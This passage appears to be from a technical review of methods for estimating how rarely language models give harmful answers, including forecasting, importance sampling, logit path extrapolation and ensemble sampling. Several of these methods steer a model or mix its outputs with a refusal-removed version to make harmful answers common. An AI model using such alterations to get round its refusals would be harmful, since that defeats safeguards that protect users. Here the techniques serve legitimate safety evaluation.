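Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes could inflate the last column. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests at least once even if every answer were safe. Olmo's lower figure suggests that false alarms were much rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

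### Forecasting from the most failure-prone inputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small sample of requests to forecast the worst request in a much larger one. Their method needs requests drawn in the same way as those in use, and an estimate of p, the chance of failure, for each request. It then has three steps:

1. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
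2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to the score that only one request in n should reach, and convert this score back to a probability.

Suppose in a sample of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has a failure chance of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a chance of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be about 2.7 for one request in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests should then fail about 1.7% of the time, although no request in the sample failed more than about once in 10,000 attempts.

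The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. The linear pattern holds for many distributions but not all. A forecast from ten requests also depends heavily on which ten they are.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, mostly using the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as p because it can be computed in a single run of the model. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all sample sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large.

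The researchers did not test what happens when the requests a model receives in use differ from those in the sample. People who look for weaknesses change their requests when one fails, so a sample of past requests may not represent future ones. The forecasts also covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as the sample, far fewer than the billions that a popular chatbot receives.

### Estimating the chance of a harmful answer

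Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of failure for one given request. They use importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration. This requires access to the model's weights, examples of safe and unsafe answers, and a judge. They proceed as follows:

1. Calculate the average difference between the model's internal values on unsafe and safe examples.
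2. Add a multiple of this difference while the model runs, so that it gives more harmful answers.
3. Keep the altered model close to the original by mixing their next-token probabilities, or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. A tenth of the requests serves to choose the settings.
4. Draw k answers from the altered model and weight each failure by how likely the original model was to give that answer:

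Estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ (probability under the original / probability under the altered model), summed over the failures

For example, suppose a model should always answer in English but very occasionally answers in French, and an altered version is 10,000 times as likely to give any particular French answer. If 100 of the altered model's 1,000 answers are in French, each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the original model's estimated failure rate is one in 100,000. The original model would need about 100,000 attempts to produce one French answer.

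This estimate is unbiased if the altered model can produce every failure that the original can. But a limited sample can still miss an important kind of failure that the altered model seldom produces. For example, if the original model sometimes switches to Latin and the altered model hardly ever does, the estimate will usually be too low.

The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But the comparison used 10,000 ordinarily sampled answers per request and left out requests with no failures, so it could not check rates below about one in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹².

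Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. The rewording often changed the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst rewording. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to other wordings of the same request. The researchers then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst failure rates among the rest, and the predictions were good. This test was fairly easy because the random split put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

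### Rare event analysis

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, divide the work into defining a rare event, estimating its probability and exploring examples of it. They studied a small model trained on children's stories and asked how often it writes text that is very hard to read. To define "hard to read", they used a standard formula:

Readability index = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

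A higher index means harder text. To estimate how often high values occur, a program cuts a finished story at a random point, and the model writes a new ending. The program then keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours higher values. It repeats this many times, favouring higher values more and more strongly, and a final calculation removes the effect of this bias from the probabilities.

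When each approach used about 400 million tokens, this method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could. Some of the smallest estimates changed by almost 100% when the researchers doubled the number of steps, so they consider these estimates reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

The hard-to-read stories in the examples were often highly repetitive. In one, a nonsense name, "Trurururu", ran on for dozens of syllables. A word that long greatly increases the average number of characters per word, so the index was partly measuring repetition rather than difficult prose. Counting repeated tokens could catch such text while the model is still writing, with little extra compute.

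In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested this sampler on a simpler event, whether a chosen token appears in a text. They could calculate the true probability accurately by adding up the probabilities the model assigned to the token at each step, even when the token did not appear. With a limited budget, the sampler worked for moderately rare tokens but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

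Their own method trains a copy of the model to produce the event and then reweights the results, as in importance sampling. For GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the true probability when that probability was between one in 10 million and one in a billion. Each estimate used only 128 texts, after training on 38,400. Errors could be larger for harmful answers, which are harder to define than a single token and can take many more forms.

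Yang and colleagues measure errors in orders of magnitude and count an estimate of zero as a complete failure. They avoid relative squared error because it could make a method that always estimates zero look better than one that is occasionally much too high. Under that measure, an estimate of zero has an error of only 1, while an estimate 100 times too high has an error of 9,801.

### Logit path extrapolation

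Logit path extrapolation, introduced in 2026, uses a related model in which the failure is common. Its developers took Qwen 3 4B and a version of it altered to remove refusals. At each step, they mixed the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into next-token probabilities:

Mixed logits = α × original logits + (1 − α) × altered logits

At α = 1 the mixture is the original model, and at α = 0 it is the altered one. The evaluator starts with α near 1 and lowers it until at least half of the answers are failures. The evaluator then raises α back towards 1, measuring the failure rate at several values. Finally, the evaluator fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate and extends the line to α = 1.

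Suppose 100 answers at each setting give 32 failures at α = 0.50, 10 at 0.55 and 3 at 0.60. The fitted line predicts a failure rate of about 2 in a million for the original model. With 5 failures at 0.60 instead of 3, it would predict about 28 in a million. A small chance difference can therefore change the forecast more than tenfold. The true trend might also curve beyond the measured points.

The developers tested the method on harmful requests on which the original model had not failed in 100 attempts. They checked whether it could distinguish requests on which the model failed at least once in 100,000 attempts from those on which it never failed. The method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. This comparison measures how well the method ranks requests, not how accurate its estimated rates are, since estimates that were all 100 times too high would give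 the same ranking. The method also outperformed a simpler form of importance sampling, which drew every answer from the fully altered model and lacked the tuning that Angell and colleagues used.

### When the altered model fails differently

Reichherzer and colleagues compared extrapolation with reweighting on security mistakes in code. They took two versions of Qwen3-8B, either from before and after training against these mistakes or from earlier and later in that training. They then exaggerated the difference between the two to make the mistakes common. Their method, ALE, extends a line from 1,024 answers at a single setting and calculates the line's slope from the answers' probabilities. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates counted directly.

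The next table shows five of the harder cases, in which the model wrote whole functions. It gives each estimate divided by the directly counted rate, so 1 is a perfect match. The first column shows how many of the directly counted failures involved a program that the amplified model also wrote.

| Failures also found in the amplified sample | Extrapolation | Reweighting the same sample |
|---|---|---|
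| 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Reweighting worked well when the amplified model made the same mistakes as the original, but could be far off when it didn't. In the first row, its estimate was about 75 times too low. Extrapolation was usually closer in such cases, though not always accurate. An evaluator can't know which case applies without the direct count, which takes many samples, so a large disagreement between the two estimates is a useful warning. The direct counts in these rows are also uncertain, because they contained only 5 to 29 failures.

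Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of an altered one. Their program pauses the model partway through many answers, copies the ones that seem likely to fail and drops some of the others. If it splits an answer with a weight of 0.01 into ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.001. If two of the copies end in failure, they add 0.002 to the estimated failure rate. The estimate is unbiased even if the program is bad at spotting answers that are likely to fail, but the method then saves little work. Evaluators can also reuse the answers if they later change the definition of failure.

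### What the methods measure

| Method | Rare inputs | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Forecasts the most failure-prone request in a larger sample of the same kind | Needs the chance of failure for each request in the sample |
| Angell and colleagues | Covers only the requests that the evaluator supplies | Estimates the chance of a harmful answer to each request |
| Dorman and colleagues | Covers only the prompts that the evaluator supplies | Estimates how often a score is extreme, and provides examples |
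| Logit path extrapolation | Covers only the requests or tests that the evaluator supplies | Estimates the chance of failure from a model that fails more often |

An evaluator could combine the methods by using importance sampling to estimate the chance of failure for each request, then using the highest estimates to forecast the chance of failure for the worst request in a larger sample.

In this table, a "rare input" is a request with an unusually high chance of failure. It need not be rare in the training data, and none of these methods measures how often the model has seen similar requests. But they could improve a test that does measure this. Suppose a model fails on one in a million attempts at common harmful requests and one in 1,000 attempts at rare ones. The frequency gap is only 0.1 percentage points, although failure is 1,000 times as likely on the rare requests. A test with 1,000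 attempts of each kind would find no failures more than a third of the time. Estimating both rates with these methods and dividing one by the other would reveal the difference.

### Why a rate does not identify the cause

Two models can have the same failure rate for different reasons. Suppose Model A uses a shortcut, refusing harmful requests only when they contain familiar alarming words, and one harmful request in 10,000 lacks those words. Model B recognises every harmful request but has a one-in-10,000 chance of giving a bad answer each time.

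Estimating Model A's failure rate on each request would show that its failures are concentrated in a few requests. It would not show why, since those requests might also be longer, in another language or on an unfamiliar topic. Similarly, the rewordings in the study by Angell and colleagues show that wording matters but not why, because each one changes several things at once.

To test for the shortcut, the evaluator can compare failure rates on the same harmful requests with and without the alarming words. Suppose the estimated rates are 2 in a million with the words and 300 in a million without them. An ordinary test with 1,000 attempts per group would probably show no failures in either group, even though the estimated rates differ by a factor of 150.

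Even then, the difference may come from the estimation method. If the altered model reproduces the original's failures well for one wording but not for the other, the two estimates can differ even though the true rates are the same. Ordinary sampling from the original model, using the wording with the higher estimate, is a useful check. At a rate of 300 failures in a million, 10,000 attempts should produce about three failures.
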